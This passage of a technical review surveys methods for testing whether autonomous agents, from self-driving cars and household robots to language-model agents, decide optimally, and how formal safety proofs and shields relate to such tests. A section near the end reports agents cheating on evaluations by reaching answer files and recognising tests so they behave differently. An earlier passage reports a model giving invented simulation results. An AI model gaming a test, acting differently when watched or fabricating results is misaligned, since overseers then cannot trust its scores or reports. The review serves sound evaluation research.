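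1. Add a vehicle or traffic cone, remove one that it added earlier, or replace one. The traffic in the original scene stays the same.
2. Run the car in the altered scene, and discard the scene if the car crashes or fails to finish.
3. Compare the new path with the original one, and report a non-optimal decision if they differ too much.
4. Of the scenes it has not reported, keep the four with the highest scores for the next round.

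To place a moving vehicle, Decictor works out where the vehicle could go in the next two seconds. It excludes the area the tested car would cover on its original path in that time, along with the areas other traffic needs, and picks a point from what remains. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that this cannot guarantee that the best path is unaffected. When they replayed the original path in the altered scenes, the car could complete it in 97.9% of them.

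In step 3, Decictor splits the road into 2-metre squares. It counts the squares that both paths cover and divides by the number that at least one of them covers. If the result is 0.6 or less, it reports a non-optimal decision. For example, if each path covers 50 squares and they share 40, the result is 40/60, or 0.67, and the car passes the check. If they share only 35, the result is 35/65, or 0.54, and the car fails.

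The score in step 4 adds the average distance between the new path and the original to a measure of how much the car's direction, speed and acceleration have changed. A car may brake or turn slightly before it changes its path, so the behaviour measure can guide the search early on. Decictor reported an average of 63.9 non-optimal decisions across the six scenes with both parts, compared with 48.2 with distance alone and 48.6 with behaviour alone.

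The table compares searches of four hours per scene. A decision counts as confirmed only if all the paper's authors judged the new path worse.

| Method | Reported | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Decictor | 63.9 | 38.7 |
| Same alterations, chosen at random | 35.4 | 20.9 |
| Unrestricted random alterations | 16.7 | 9.5 |
| BehAVExplor, a safety-testing method | 17.2 | 8.4 |

Guiding the search nearly doubled the number of confirmed decisions but did not make the reports more reliable. Of Decictor's reports, 61% were confirmed, compared with 59% of those from random selection. The share confirmed varied between scenes, from all 9.0 reports in lane following to 1.1 of 5.8 in the sixth scene.

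Decictor needs this human check because it compares the paths' shapes, not their quality. A different path may be just as good, so the proof for the compulsory stop does not apply. A tester could replay the original path in the altered scene and compare travel times. If the original path is faster, the agent did not choose the best route.

The replay uses the added vehicle's actual movements, while the car had to predict them. In one case, the car gave up a lane change because it treated a slow vehicle as stationary, and the vehicle then moved out of the way. Whether this was a bad decision depends on how often such vehicles move. In another case, two obstacles stood near the exit of a junction without blocking the lane. The car was 2.1 metres wide but treated the 3.5-metre lane as impassable. This is better evidence of a fault, because the simulator gave the car accurate positions for the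 obstacles and they were not going to move.

### Household robots

Wu and colleagues tested four neural-network planners that guide a simulated robot to objects in a house. They altered each task in one of four ways, none of which should reduce the number of steps.

- **Position:** the robot heads for a different object for a quarter of the original number of steps, then returns to its original goal.
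- **Action:** the tester replaces the action halfway through the run with another one.
- **Condition:** the task becomes stricter. In the experiments, the tester narrows the camera's field of view to as little as 75% of its original width.
- **Scene:** the materials or lighting change, but the layout does not.

In one test, the robot took 367 steps to reach a toilet, but only 113 when the tester added an intermediate goal. The violation rate averaged 31.9% across the four planners. The table compares the four relations with six other methods.

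| Method | Average violation rate |
|---|---|
| Scene | 37.0% |
| Condition | 36.9% |
| Position | 33.6% |
| Action | 20.3% |
| Earlier metamorphic test, several transformations | 27.3% |
| Earlier metamorphic test, added obstacles | 20.3% |
| Replanning from points along the route | 12.2% |
| Rule against revisiting places | 5.1% |
| Random changes to the planner's network, two methods | 2.2% and 3.2% |

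The abstract mentions six baselines, while the introduction mentions four with an average of 5.7%, which matches the average of the four that do not use metamorphic testing. The best of the six reached 27.3%, so the new method leads by 4.6 percentage points, or about 17% in relative terms. A higher rate is better only if the violations are real mistakes.

### When a detour finds the target by luck

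The proof for the compulsory stop assumed that the robot knew the map and where its goal was, whereas Wu and colleagues' robots have to find the target with a camera. The 113-step run shows that a shorter route existed, but the robot may have had no way of knowing about it.

Suppose a robot in a hall is looking for a ball. The ball is in the left room with probability 0.8 and otherwise in the right room. Each room is 10 steps from the hall, in opposite directions. If the robot looks in the left room first, it takes 10 steps when the ball is there and 30 when it is not, for an average of 14. Looking in the right room first averages 26 steps, so the robot should start on the left.

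Now the tester adds a required stop in the right room. In the one house in five where the ball is in that room, the robot takes 10 steps instead of 30. This violates the relation, even though the original decision was optimal. If the two rooms were equally likely, an optimal robot could violate the relation in half of all houses.

The relation does hold when we average over the robot's belief. Without the instruction to stop, the robot could still follow any policy that obeys it, and would see the same things along the way. So the best average number of steps with the stop cannot be lower than without it. In this example, the averages are 26 steps with the stop and 14 without.

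This argument holds only if the tester chooses the stop without using the ball's location. If the stop were always in the room with the ball, an optimal robot that averaged 14 steps without the stop would average 10 with it, and would wrongly seem suboptimal.

A relation holds on average across houses if the robot in the original task could imitate any policy from the altered task. In a single house, an optimal robot that has to search can still violate every relation in the table.

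| Alteration | Does the relation hold on average? |
|---|---|
| Compulsory stop | Yes, if the choice of stop does not depend on the target's location |
| Forced action | Yes, if the tester fixes the action and its timing in advance |
| Stricter goal | Yes, if meeting it also meets the original goal |
| Narrower view | Yes, if the tester only crops the image; not if the target also appears larger |
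| New lighting or materials | Only if they do not make anything easier to recognise |
| Removed obstacle | Only if the obstacle gave the robot no useful information |

Relaxations have limited use when the state is hidden, as the last row shows. An office robot that is unsure which floor it is on might recognise the fourth floor by a cupboard in the corridor. Removing the cupboard clears the way, but even an optimal robot may then take longer to work out where it is.

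Some of Wu and colleagues' alterations do not meet these conditions. Wu and colleagues time the forced action and the detour by the length of the original run, which depends on where the target was. Their explanations of individual cases also suggest that the alterations changed what information the robot had. In one case, the detour let the robot explore more of the house early on. In another, a narrower view made a chair fill more of the image, so the robot recognised it sooner. Dimmer lighting made a bed stand out and cut a search from 149 steps to 44. In the brighter version, the robot had entered the room with the bed and failed to notice it. This failure is a weakness in recognition, but it does not show that the robot chose badly given what it had recognised.

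We therefore cannot infer how often these robots decide badly from the violation rate alone. One planner, which was given perfect object detection by the simulator, violated the position relation in 50.3% of tests. A detour that shortened half the routes and lengthened the other half by the same amount would produce about the same rate without changing the average length. Wu and colleagues do not report the average number of steps before and after each alteration, which would distinguish this case from one in which routes became shorter on average. If the planner or simulator is random in any way, the tester should also repeat the unaltered task, since some second runs will be shorter by chance.

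A tester who wants to keep the original proof can give the robot a map with the target marked. If the robot still takes 367 steps without the extra stop and 113 with it, then the robot had the information to find the shorter route.

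## Tests of language-model agents on decisions with known best answers

Giving a household robot a marked map lets the tester see exactly what information the robot had. This is harder to see with a language-model agent, because its observations and actions are mostly text. *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) gives the example of WebShop, a simulated online shop. The agent reads the shopper's instruction, the current page and the record of the run so far, then replies with a command such as a search or a click on "buy now". The task is a POMDP, but the tester rarely knows its probabilities.

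The agent also has no explicit reward or belief. A request for "a cheap, comfortable chair" doesn't specify how much comfort is worth, so two purchases may both be defensible. A tester can ask the agent for its probabilities, but the answers depend on how the tester asks. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, asked three models about related future events and checked for contradictions, such as probabilities of 0.6 and 0.5 for two outcomes that cannot both happen. In separate conversations, more than half of the scenarios usually produced a contradiction. Within a single conversation, the rate fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one scenario in 30 for Gemma 4 31B.

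*DORA Explorer* (2026) lists further complications: random variation between replies, malformed replies, and the need to translate text into actions. A tester should therefore repeat each task, vary its wording, and count malformed replies separately from bad decisions.

The main remedy is to build a task with known probabilities and rewards, describe it in words, and compute the best decision separately. For example, a prompt could describe the parcel robot's corridors and give the travel times, a blockage probability of 0.2 and the goal of minimising average time. The only right answer would be the short corridor.

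### Regret over repeated decisions

An early study of this kind is *Do LLM Agents Have Regret?* by Park, Liu and colleagues (2024). In each round, the model assigns a probability to each of two actions. The environment then reveals what each action cost, and the model sees the full history before the next round. If ℓ_t(a) is the cost of action a in round t and π_t(a) is the probability the model gave it, the regret after T rounds is

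Σ_t Σ_a π_t(a) ℓ_t(a) − min over a of Σ_t ℓ_t(a).

Regret compares the agent with the best single action chosen in hindsight, so an agent that switches actions well can have negative regret. Using only the history, several simple algorithms drive the average regret per round towards zero on every sequence of bounded losses. An agent whose average regret stays high is therefore deciding worse than it could with the same information.

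GPT-4 had low regret on most of the sequences, including one in which the action with the lower loss alternated. Park and colleagues then designed two harder sequences.

- **Noisy alternation:** in round t, one action costs between 9 and 10 and the other costs 25/t, up to a maximum of 10. The actions swap roles every round. An agent that always picks the action with the lower total so far soon picks the expensive one every time.
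- **Adaptive costs:** after the model gives its probabilities, the adversary charges 10 for the more probable action and nothing for the other.

Against adaptive losses, an agent that puts all its probability on one action loses 10 every round. Always choosing the better of the two actions would lose at most 5 per round on average, so the agent's regret is at least 5 per round. An agent that splits its probability almost evenly, slightly favouring the action with the lower total loss, loses just over 5 per round and has almost no regret.

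Park and colleagues ran each sequence 20 times and could not reject, for either GPT-4 or GPT-4 Turbo, the hypothesis that regret grew in proportion to the number of rounds. This is evidence of a weakness, but it does not prove that regret would keep growing at this rate.

The format of the history also affected performance. On another sequence, where the costs alternated for a while and then stopped changing, GPT-4 beat the standard algorithms when it saw every past cost but did much worse than them when it saw only the totals. In longer tests of 500 rounds with random costs, GPT-4o received totals and its regret grew roughly as t^0.85, compared with t^0.6 for a standard algorithm. At those rates, doubling the number of rounds would multiply GPT-4o's regret by about 1.8 and the standard algorithm's by about 1.5.

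Studies of newer models have mostly used other tasks, so they don't show whether those models would fail on the same two sequences. They do measure how well the models update their beliefs and explore, both of which are necessary for low regret.

### Beliefs compared with an exact calculation

Filbry and colleagues built ProteinWorld, a program that invents protein classes and laboratory experiments so that a model cannot rely on remembered facts. Each world has eight classes and six experiments. The model receives all the probabilities, chooses experiments, and states its belief about which class a hidden protein belongs to. The tester computes the correct belief from the same results and uses relative entropy to measure its distance from the model's belief. Relative entropy also served to limit the adversary's choice of blockage probability. For example, if there are two classes with correct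 probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and the model states 0.5 for each, the distance is 0.19.

This comparison isolates belief updating because both sides have the same evidence. Another comparison lets an ideal agent choose its own experiments, so it also measures how well the model chooses experiments. In 40 runs, models without step-by-step reasoning ended up assigning the true class a probability over 30 percentage points lower than the ideal agent's. With reasoning, the newer models' beliefs were almost exact, and Gemma 4 31B matched the ideal agent.

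A harder version has no exact formula and requires simulation. Gemini 2.5 Pro identified this, but without a way to run code it sometimes reported invented simulation results. With access to Python, it wrote a working simulation and matched the ideal agent, so the test evaluates an agent's tools as well as its model.

ProteinWorld supplies every probability, which real tasks seldom do. In simulated court cases, *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) found only moderate correlations between large models' beliefs and the calculated ones. The models' beliefs still deviated from the calculated ones when the prompt told the models to follow Bayesian updating.

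### Exploration with a limited budget

An agent with accurate beliefs can still make bad choices. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025) reports that Gemma 2 27B reasoned correctly in 87% of cases, but 58% of the actions that followed correct reasoning were greedy, meaning that the model picked the best-looking action it had already tried instead of the optimal one. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) reports that reasoning models mentioned exploration in 92% of their reasoning records. How strongly they expressed an intention to explore was uncorrelated with two measures of actual exploration and only weakly correlated with a third. Testers should therefore judge agents by their actions rather than their explanations.

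JafariRaviz, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Failing to Explore*, generate tasks with traps. In HillSearch, the model looks for the highest point of a hidden curve that has many moderate peaks and one tall, narrow one. In TreeSearch, some branches offer good rewards early but little later, while others start badly and end well. The tester can make the tall peak narrower or the traps more tempting. With 36 queries, GPT-5 without extended reasoning reached 85% of the maximum in HillSearch and 58% in TreeSearch, while simple scripted strategies reached 94% in both. Tests on 50 instances of each task confirmed the general pattern.

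The scripts receive the same feedback as the models, but their designers knew that the tasks reward wide exploration. The HillSearch script, for example, uses 80% of its queries on points spread across the range. Splitting one budget among several independent runs and keeping the best result gives better evidence. JafariRaviz and colleagues prove that this cannot help an optimal agent in their tasks, because a single run could make all the same queries. Splitting the budget did help the language models, so their single runs were not optimal. This test is a metamorphic relation, like the compulsory stop, and needs no script.

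Agents can make mistakes other than exploring too little. *Explore or Confirm?* (Karim and Keon, 2026) gave five models 60 noisy measurements to find a good protein among 160,000 candidates. A high reading may be luck, so an agent must divide its budget between measuring new candidates and repeating measurements. The study used three sets of candidates, one artificial and two from real proteins with the names scrambled. The best candidate in each set scores 8.76.

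| Agent | Repeats, artificial set | Final pick | Repeats, protein GB1 | Final pick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 75% | 7.62 | 63% | 4.78 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94% | 7.70 | 92% | 1.12 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 91% | 7.76 | 96% | 0.84 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 44% | 7.67 | 19% | 6.36 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14% | 7.69 | 11% | 4.90 |
| Simple script | 24% | 7.87 | 1% | 6.09 |

All five models did slightly worse than the script on the artificial set, but Karim and Keon tuned the script after the runs. On GB1, three models did clearly or far worse than the script and repeated most of their measurements. GPT-6.1 Sol's lead over the script is uncertain.

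Karim and Keon split each shortfall into two parts: how far the best measured candidate was from the best available one, and how far the final pick was from the best measured one. On the artificial set, the three models that repeated most lost 0.94 to 1.04 on the first part, compared with 0.67 for the script. Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 0.38 on the second part because it often relied on a single measurement. Noise makes some of this second loss unavoidable, so the script's loss of 0.23 is a useful comparison. A list of untried candidates reduced repetition in all three models that had repeated too much, apparently because they had run short of new ideas.

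Agents also rarely change strategy on longer projects. Lim, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI*, studied 1,338 runs in which agents trained other language models. The agents changed strategy in only 2.1% of the steps from one training run to the next. Giving them one instruction partway through improved the result by up to 17.44 points on the same budget, so better decisions were possible in at least some runs.

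By contrast, *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025) found that several models came close to standard exploration strategies in a card-choice task and learned faster than people. But psychologists have long used such tasks, so the models' training data may have included descriptions of how to play them.

A program can also search for hard cases, so that testers don't have to rely on traps written by a designer. *Frontier Learning* (2026) describes a method that keeps a collection of puzzles, maths problems and graph problems, prioritises those with high estimated regret, and alters them to create new ones. The method is meant for training language models, but a tester could run the same search against a fixed model. The search works only for tasks that a program can generate.

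### Finding the first bad step in a plan

In *Localizing and Correcting Errors for LLM-Based Planners*, Kumar and Cohen (2026) use simulators and planners to find where a language model's plan goes wrong. The model writes its plan step by step, and a simulator replays it until the first illegal move, such as walking through a wall, because the steps after that have no meaning. In four of the five kinds of task, the method can also find the first legal step that is not optimal. It adds the correct answer for each faulty step to the prompt as an example for later problems.

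The table shows results for DeepSeek V3 on 100 routes through a small two-room grid.

| Method | Legal | Reached the goal | Shortest route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions only | 16% | 0% | 0% |
| Majority vote over five answers | 59% | 45% | 43% |
| Step-by-step format | 40% | 33% | 28% |
| Same format with corrections from 60 problems | 89% | 89% | 77% |

After the corrections, all 89 legal plans reached the goal, but 12 took a longer route than necessary. The model had the full map and nothing was random, so these 12 plans were clearly non-optimal, though a check for illegal moves would miss them.

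Legal moves do not always lead to the goal. In Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, 46% of the corrected plans were legal but only 20% succeeded. Pushing a box into a corner is legal but can make the puzzle impossible to solve. A tester needs a planner to detect that mistake.

### Returning a robot to a recorded decision

When no planner can compute the best action, a tester can return the agent to a saved state and try alternatives. In *Beyond Visual Quality*, Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2026) did this with Cosmos Policy, a model that generates robot actions together with images of their expected results. They recorded 48 states from four simulated household tasks and generated 16 possible action sequences for each state. From each state, they executed the first 16 actions of a sequence and then let the usual policy continue.

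Choosing a sequence at random succeeded 68.9% of the time. An oracle with access to all the results, which picked a successful sequence whenever there was one, reached 79.2%. The whole difference came from six states, the only ones where the choice affected success. Every sequence succeeded in 32 of the other states and failed in the remaining ten.

The 79.2% is an upper limit on what better selection could achieve with these sequences, not a standard the robot should have met. The oracle chooses after seeing the outcomes, so its score includes luck. In the six mixed states, an average of 17.7% of the sequences succeeded. Suppose all 16 sequences in such a state were equally good and each succeeded independently with that probability. No information available beforehand could raise the robot's success rate above 17.7%, but the oracle would succeed about 96% of the time because it fails only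 when all 16 do. The oracle's score also rises as the tester adds sequences, from 72.9% with four to 79.2% with 16, although the robot has no more information.

Yuan and colleagues also tried three scores that the robot could compute from its predictions before acting. Choosing actions by these scores succeeded in 66.7% to 68.8% of states, no better than choosing at random. A further experiment with 64 states from different stages of the tasks gave similar results: 50.2% for random choice, 59.4% for the oracle and 51.6% for the best score. Either the predictions lacked the information needed to identify which action would work, or the scores did not capture it.

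As with other simulated failures, proving that the robot made a bad decision would require running the simulation repeatedly with new random draws and comparing the robot with a decision-maker limited to what the robot could observe.

### Cheating and recognition of tests

An agent may get a high score without doing the task, for example by finding the file that contains the answers. The result then depends on how the tester scores such runs. METR, which measures AI capabilities, estimates how many hours a skilled person would need for tasks that a model can complete half the time. In June 2026, its estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3, 71 or over 270 hours, depending on how METR scored cheating. Testers should keep the answers out of the agent's reach, inspect the runs, and report the results under each scoring rule.

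An agent may also recognise an artificial task as a test and behave differently than it would in real use. Invented protein names make it harder to answer from memory, but they may make the test easier to recognise. A tester can present the same decision in several settings, for example by rewriting the corridor problem as a courier's choice between two roads with the same times and probabilities. If only one option is best and the agent's answer changes between settings, at least one of its answers was not optimal. Consistent answers don't rule out the possibility that the agent recognised every version as a test.

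## Formal proofs of safety, and what adversarial tests add

A test covers only the cases that the tester runs, and an agent that recognises a test may behave differently elsewhere. A safety proof shows that the agent never reaches an unsafe state, even in cases that nobody thought to try, provided that the agent and its environment behave as the model describes.

Suppose a robot drives along a corridor towards a wall at the 10-metre mark. Each step takes it halfway to the 9-metre mark, so from position x it moves to (x + 9)/2. From anywhere between 0 and 9 metres, its next position is between 4.5 and 9 metres, which is still inside the original range. The same holds for every later step, so the robot never hits the wall. A range that the robot cannot leave once it is inside is called an invariant.

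The proof can also allow for uncertainty. If the wheels may slip by up to 0.4 metres in either direction at each step, the range from 0 to 9.8 metres is an invariant, because the farthest position the robot can reach from within that range is (9.8 + 9)/2 + 0.4 = 9.8 metres. If they may slip by up to 0.6 metres, the robot is no longer safe, because three full forward slips in a row would take it from 9 metres to 9.6, then 9.9, and then into the wall.

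### Proofs for neural networks

A neural network's choices rarely follow a simple formula. Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026), in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, distinguish proofs about a single decision from proofs about a whole run. Their single-decision example is a robot with an obstacle directly ahead. Its network scores three actions (forward, left and right), and the robot takes the one with the highest score. The proof has to show that forward never scores highest for any sensor reading within the expected noise.

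One method computes the lowest and highest value that each score can take. Suppose the sensor reads a distance d between 0.4 and 0.6 metres, the score for forward is 2d, and the score for left is d + 0.75. Forward then lies between 0.8 and 1.2, and left between 1.15 and 1.35. These ranges overlap, so the check is inconclusive, but splitting the readings at 0.5 resolves this. Below 0.5, forward is at most 1.0 and left is at least 1.15. Above 0.5, forward is at most 1.2 and left is at least 1.25, so left scores higher than forward across the whole range. Checking a large network may take exponentially many splits in the worst case, because the underlying problem is NP-hard.

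A policy can pass this check at every step and still fail over a long run, as small errors build up. A proof about the whole run must therefore include a model of the environment. The verification tool starts with a set of possible states, computes a set that contains every state the agent could reach after one step, and repeats this for each later step. Each set is usually a little too large, and the excess grows with the number of steps. Eventually the tool may be unable to rule out a collision that could never happen.

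### Grouping states with predicates

*Neural Network Action Policy Verification via Predicate Abstraction* (Vinzent, Steinmetz and Hoffmann, 2022) groups states by yes-or-no conditions, called predicates, instead of tracking each state separately. In one test problem, a truck delivering packages must not cross a bridge with too heavy a load. The predicates might be "the truck is on the bridge" and "the load is over the limit", which divide the states into four groups. The method links group A to group B if the policy could move the truck from at least one state in A to a state in B. If no chain of links leads from a starting group to an unsafe one, the policy is safe.

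A chain that reaches an unsafe group may be a false alarm, because the state where one link ends can differ from the state where the next begins. Adding predicates makes the groups smaller and reduces false alarms, but creates more groups to check. For each link, a solver must determine whether the network would choose a particular action in at least one state of the group, which requires a constraint for every neuron.

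Vinzent and colleagues tested policies with two hidden layers of 16, 32 or 64 neurons each, and gave each run 12 hours and 4 GB of memory. The table shows what they proved in three of the problems.

| Problem | Unsafe if | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld, 6 or 8 blocks | Too many blocks are on the table | All starting groups safe |
| Sliding puzzle, 8 tiles | Tiles are in forbidden positions | 4,839 of 4,900 starting groups safe |
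| Racetrack, 1,000 starts | The car hits a wall | Nothing proved until every group held a single state |

Checking the reachable states one by one took less than a second per policy in Racetrack but ran out of memory on every other problem.

In 2022 a person had to choose the predicates. Vinzent, Sharma and Hoffmann automated this step in *Neural Policy Safety Verification via Predicate Abstraction* (2023). When their program finds a chain of links to an unsafe group, it checks whether the policy could follow that chain. If so, the program has found a real failure. Otherwise, it adds predicates that rule out the false chain and tries again.

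The most recent extension, *Probabilistic Safety Verification of Neural Policies via Predicate Abstraction* (Vinzent, Hermanns and Hoffmann, 2026), covers random outcomes. It proves upper and lower bounds on the probability of reaching an unsafe state, assuming that a worst-case adversary makes every choice the model leaves open. On randomized versions of the earlier test problems, the method found informative bounds, while standard probabilistic model checkers solved almost nothing.

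*A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (2023) points out that predicate abstraction requires access to the network's internals and a formal model of the task. A tester who can only send inputs to an agent and read its replies has neither.

### Proofs about what an agent believes

In *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2018) study agents whose programs contain explicit beliefs, goals and plans, while a separate control system handles tasks such as steering. They prove that the agent never deliberately chooses an option it believes to be unsafe. This property concerns only the agent's decisions, whereas the usual safety property, that nothing bad ever happens, also depends on the effects of those decisions.

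To prove a safety property, a model checker explores the agent's program under every possible combination of incoming observations. With ten yes-or-no sensors, for example, there are 1,024 combinations at each step. Because the method checks the agent's response to all of them, it doesn't need a detailed model of the physical world. Dennis, Fisher and colleagues applied it to search-and-rescue robots, satellites and a car with adaptive cruise control.

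A robot misled by a faulty sensor, as the parcel robot was by its false reading, can hit someone without choosing anything it believed to be unsafe. But the proof takes the agent's beliefs as given, so a robot that ignored 20 blockages in its log and believed the short corridor was always clear could also pass. A tester has to check the beliefs separately, for example by comparing them with an exact calculation, as Filbry and colleagues did for language models.

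### Why a safe agent can still decide badly

A robot that never moves can be proved never to drive into a wall, and an adversary that searches only for such crashes will find nothing wrong with it.

Requiring the robot to reach a goal helps only a little. In *On Assessing The Safety of Reinforcement Learning algorithms Using Formal Methods*, Nouwou Mindom, Nikanjam and colleagues (2021) trained an agent to cross a 6 × 6 grid while an adversary tried to collide with it. The properties they checked with PRISM included the probability of reaching the opposite corner within 100 steps. The shortest route takes 10 steps, so an agent that always took 90 would still get a perfect score on this property.

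The same gap exists for aircraft. *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (2021) describes how to compute an upper bound on the probability that a collision-avoidance neural network lets two aircraft come dangerously close. The network's policy comes from a reward that penalises these encounters heavily and each alert slightly. The bound covers only the encounters, so a network that alerted pilots needlessly could still satisfy it.

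Optimality is a different kind of claim from safety, which one finite run can refute. A policy π is optimal if

V^π ≥ V^π′ for every other policy π′,

where V is again the expected return. Refuting this takes a second policy and, if chance affects the outcome, a comparison of averages.

Averages take many runs to measure precisely. If every trip takes between 4 and 20 minutes, Hoeffding's inequality puts the true average within about 1.3 minutes of the measured one after 300 independent trips, with 95% confidence. This is enough to distinguish the threshold robot's 7.2 minutes at p = 0.2 from the always-long robot's 10, but a loss of half a minute could go unnoticed.

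Proofs about averages are possible when the model is small enough for a model checker to compute the lowest expected cost. For larger systems, it may be possible to prove a weaker result, a limit on the agent's cost relative to one particular comparator.

### What a shield costs

A shield is a program that checks an agent's actions before they take effect and replaces the unsafe ones. *An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes one way to build a shield. The researchers found that existing tools could not verify a neural controller over unlimited time in a complex environment, so they built a simpler program, proved it safe, and ran it alongside the network. The simpler program doesn't need to perform as well as the network, because it takes over only when the agent is about to leave the region covered by the proof. According to Marzari and colleagues,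 researchers have so far demonstrated shields of this kind mainly in small environments with a limited number of distinct states.

A proof can show that the shield keeps the agent safe, and tests can then measure how much the shield reduces the agent's performance. Suppose the parcel robot must never take longer than 15 minutes. It cannot see whether the short corridor is blocked, so its shield always has to send it down the long one. At p = 0.2, this raises the threshold robot's average time from 7.2 to 10 minutes. No other policy that meets the deadline would be faster, so the extra 2.8 minutes are due to the deadline and not a fault in the robot. To judge the robot's own decisions, the tester should use a comparator restricted by the same shield.

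A shield can also be too cautious. Suppose the deadline is 25 minutes, but the designer wrongly assumed that a blocked trip could take 30. The shield would still close the short corridor, and the robot would lose 2.8 minutes without any gain in safety. A safety proof cannot reveal this mistake, because a shield that blocks too much is still safe. An adversary can look for it by maximising the time the shield adds to the robot's trip. Here it would set p = 0, where the shield adds 6 minutes per trip.

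### Attacks on a certified system

Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Speculative Execution for Untrusted AI Agents*, measured both safety and cost while adversaries attacked a system with a shield-like check. In their method, an untrusted source, such as a language model, proposes several actions at once. A trusted program simulates the plan and cuts it off before the first action that would break a hard limit, such as the capacity of a battery. It then accepts the longest remaining part that satisfies

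cost of this part + estimated cost afterwards ≤ (1 + τ) × estimated cost from now,

where τ is a small tolerance. If no part qualifies, a slower but trusted solver chooses the next action. For example, if the estimated cost from now is 100 and τ is 0.04, the limit is 104. A plan that costs 30 and leaves an estimated 73 to pay is acceptable, but one that leaves 80 is not.

Safety does not depend on where the proposals come from, because the system carries out only actions that the trusted program has accepted. The cost limit follows from adding up the steps. Let V(s) be the cost of letting the solver do everything from state s. If the estimates are exact, an accepted part that leads from s to s′ costs at most

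V(s) − V(s′) + τV(s).

When we add the parts together, each V(s′) cancels with the V(s) of the next part. If the solver's steps cost what V predicts, the total therefore exceeds the solver's own cost by at most τ times the sum of the V values at the start of each accepted part. Errors in the estimates add a further amount for each accepted part.

The experiments included controlling a household battery for 24 hours and scheduling a set of power generators. One adversary knew exactly how the system worked and tried to make it break a hard limit. It succeeded in all 100 battery runs and all 50 generator runs without protection, but never with protection. The protected system rejected its proposals and called the solver at every step, so the attack removed all the savings in solver calls.

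Other adversaries tried to raise the cost. The battery results show that safe decisions can still be far from the best. With the safety check alone, plans based on an ordinary forecast never broke a limit, but they cost 44.5% more than the solver's. Adding the cost check reduced this excess to 0.6%. When a neural network trained to propose expensive but permitted actions controlled the battery directly, the cost was 57% higher than the solver's. With both checks in place, it was 1.4% higher. A cruder attack, which always tried to charge the battery, still added 11.9%.

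Not every attack worsened the results. In the generator task, one adversary with a limited cost allowance led to an excess of 1.4%, compared with 2.6% for a rule of thumb in the same test. An adversary without such an allowance pushed costs beyond the intended limit. Neither adversary caused any violations.

The cost proof compares the system only with the solver, which may not be optimal. In Zhou and colleagues' battery test, a learned source of proposals achieved a lower cost than the solver on 15 of 18 days from a different season. A system that stays within its cost limit may therefore still have a noticeably higher cost than the best available policy.

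### Searching outside the proof's assumptions

A proof's assumptions define what an adversary may do. In the example of the robot and the wall, the adversary may choose any slip of up to 0.4 metres. A search for collisions within that limit can reveal only a mistake in the proof or a difference between the robot's code and the model. The adversary is more useful if the tester has it look for wasted time instead.

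Letting the adversary exceed the slip limit tests the proof's assumption. An adversary allowed slips of up to 0.6 metres finds the collision after three slips, and further searches would show that a collision becomes possible at 0.5 metres. The proof therefore has a margin of 0.1 metres, and the tester knows to measure how far the real robot's wheels slip on a wet floor and how often they slip several times in a row.

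Zhou and colleagues tested their assumption that the trusted program predicts the effect of each action correctly. They added random errors of up to 20% of the full range to its predictions and still saw no violations in 100 battery runs. The system rejected more proposals, so it cut solver calls by 44.5%, down from 63.5% without the errors. Random errors are a fairly weak test, however, because an adversary that chose the errors might find a violation that chance would rarely produce.

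Results from a model built from data also depend on the data being representative. Nouwou Mindom and colleagues built their PRISM model from 100 episodes recorded after training. Its states contain the agent's location but not the adversary's, so the computed probabilities apply only if the adversary keeps behaving as it did in those episodes. Le, Shefin and colleagues (2025) point out that a model checker's results are limited by how well the model groups states and how complete the recorded runs are. Their paper, *Verification-Guided Falsification for Safe RL via Explainable Abstraction and Risk-Aware Exploration*, addresses this weakness by combining model checking with a deliberate search for failures.

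### Tests built from a specification

A formal specification can also guide the choice of tests. *Barrier-Based Test Synthesis for Safety-Critical Systems Subject to Timed Reach-Avoid Specifications* (Akella, Ahmadi and colleagues, 2023) describes work at the California Institute of Technology on test environments that react to the robot. The specification requires the robot to reach a goal by a given time and always avoid certain obstacles.

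Their method uses control barrier functions, which measure how far a robot is from breaking a rule. If the robot must stay at least 0.3 metres from an obstacle, the function can be

h = distance to the obstacle − 0.3.

The robot is safe as long as h is not negative. A controller can ensure this by limiting how fast h falls, with a stricter limit as h gets smaller. For example, it might let the robot approach at 1 metre per second when h is 1 metre, but at only 0.1 metres per second when h is 0.1 metres.

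A similar function measures progress towards the goal. For each position x of the robot, the test places the obstacles at

argmin over placements d of [ max over safe actions u of the rate of progress towards the goal ].

The method chooses the obstacle placement for which the robot's best safe action makes the least progress. If some placement leaves no safe action, the method chooses that one. As the robot moves, the test repeats the calculation and moves the obstacles. Akella and colleagues prove that a hardest placement always exists under mild conditions, such as a bounded test area.

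The calculation doesn't use the robot's actual controller, so the same test works for any controller. It also means that the adversary is not optimal against a particular agent and may miss that agent's own weaknesses. Each placement is the hardest only for the current moment, and Akella and colleagues acknowledge that a series of such placements may not be the hardest test overall, just as blocking the first junction was a poor plan for an adversary with only one blockage.

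The hardest test can be useless because no controller could pass it. In a simulated 10 × 10 grid, the method put the obstacle on the goal, so Akella and colleagues added limits on where the obstacles could go.

With these limits in place, they tested a real four-legged robot in an area of 5 × 5 metres, where two other robots acted as moving obstacles and tried to block its way to the goal. In both trials, the robot tried to cut a corner just as an obstacle moved in, and it briefly came closer to the obstacle than the 0.3-metre minimum before correcting itself. These violations refute the claim that the robot always keeps its distance, but two trials are too few to estimate how often it fails.

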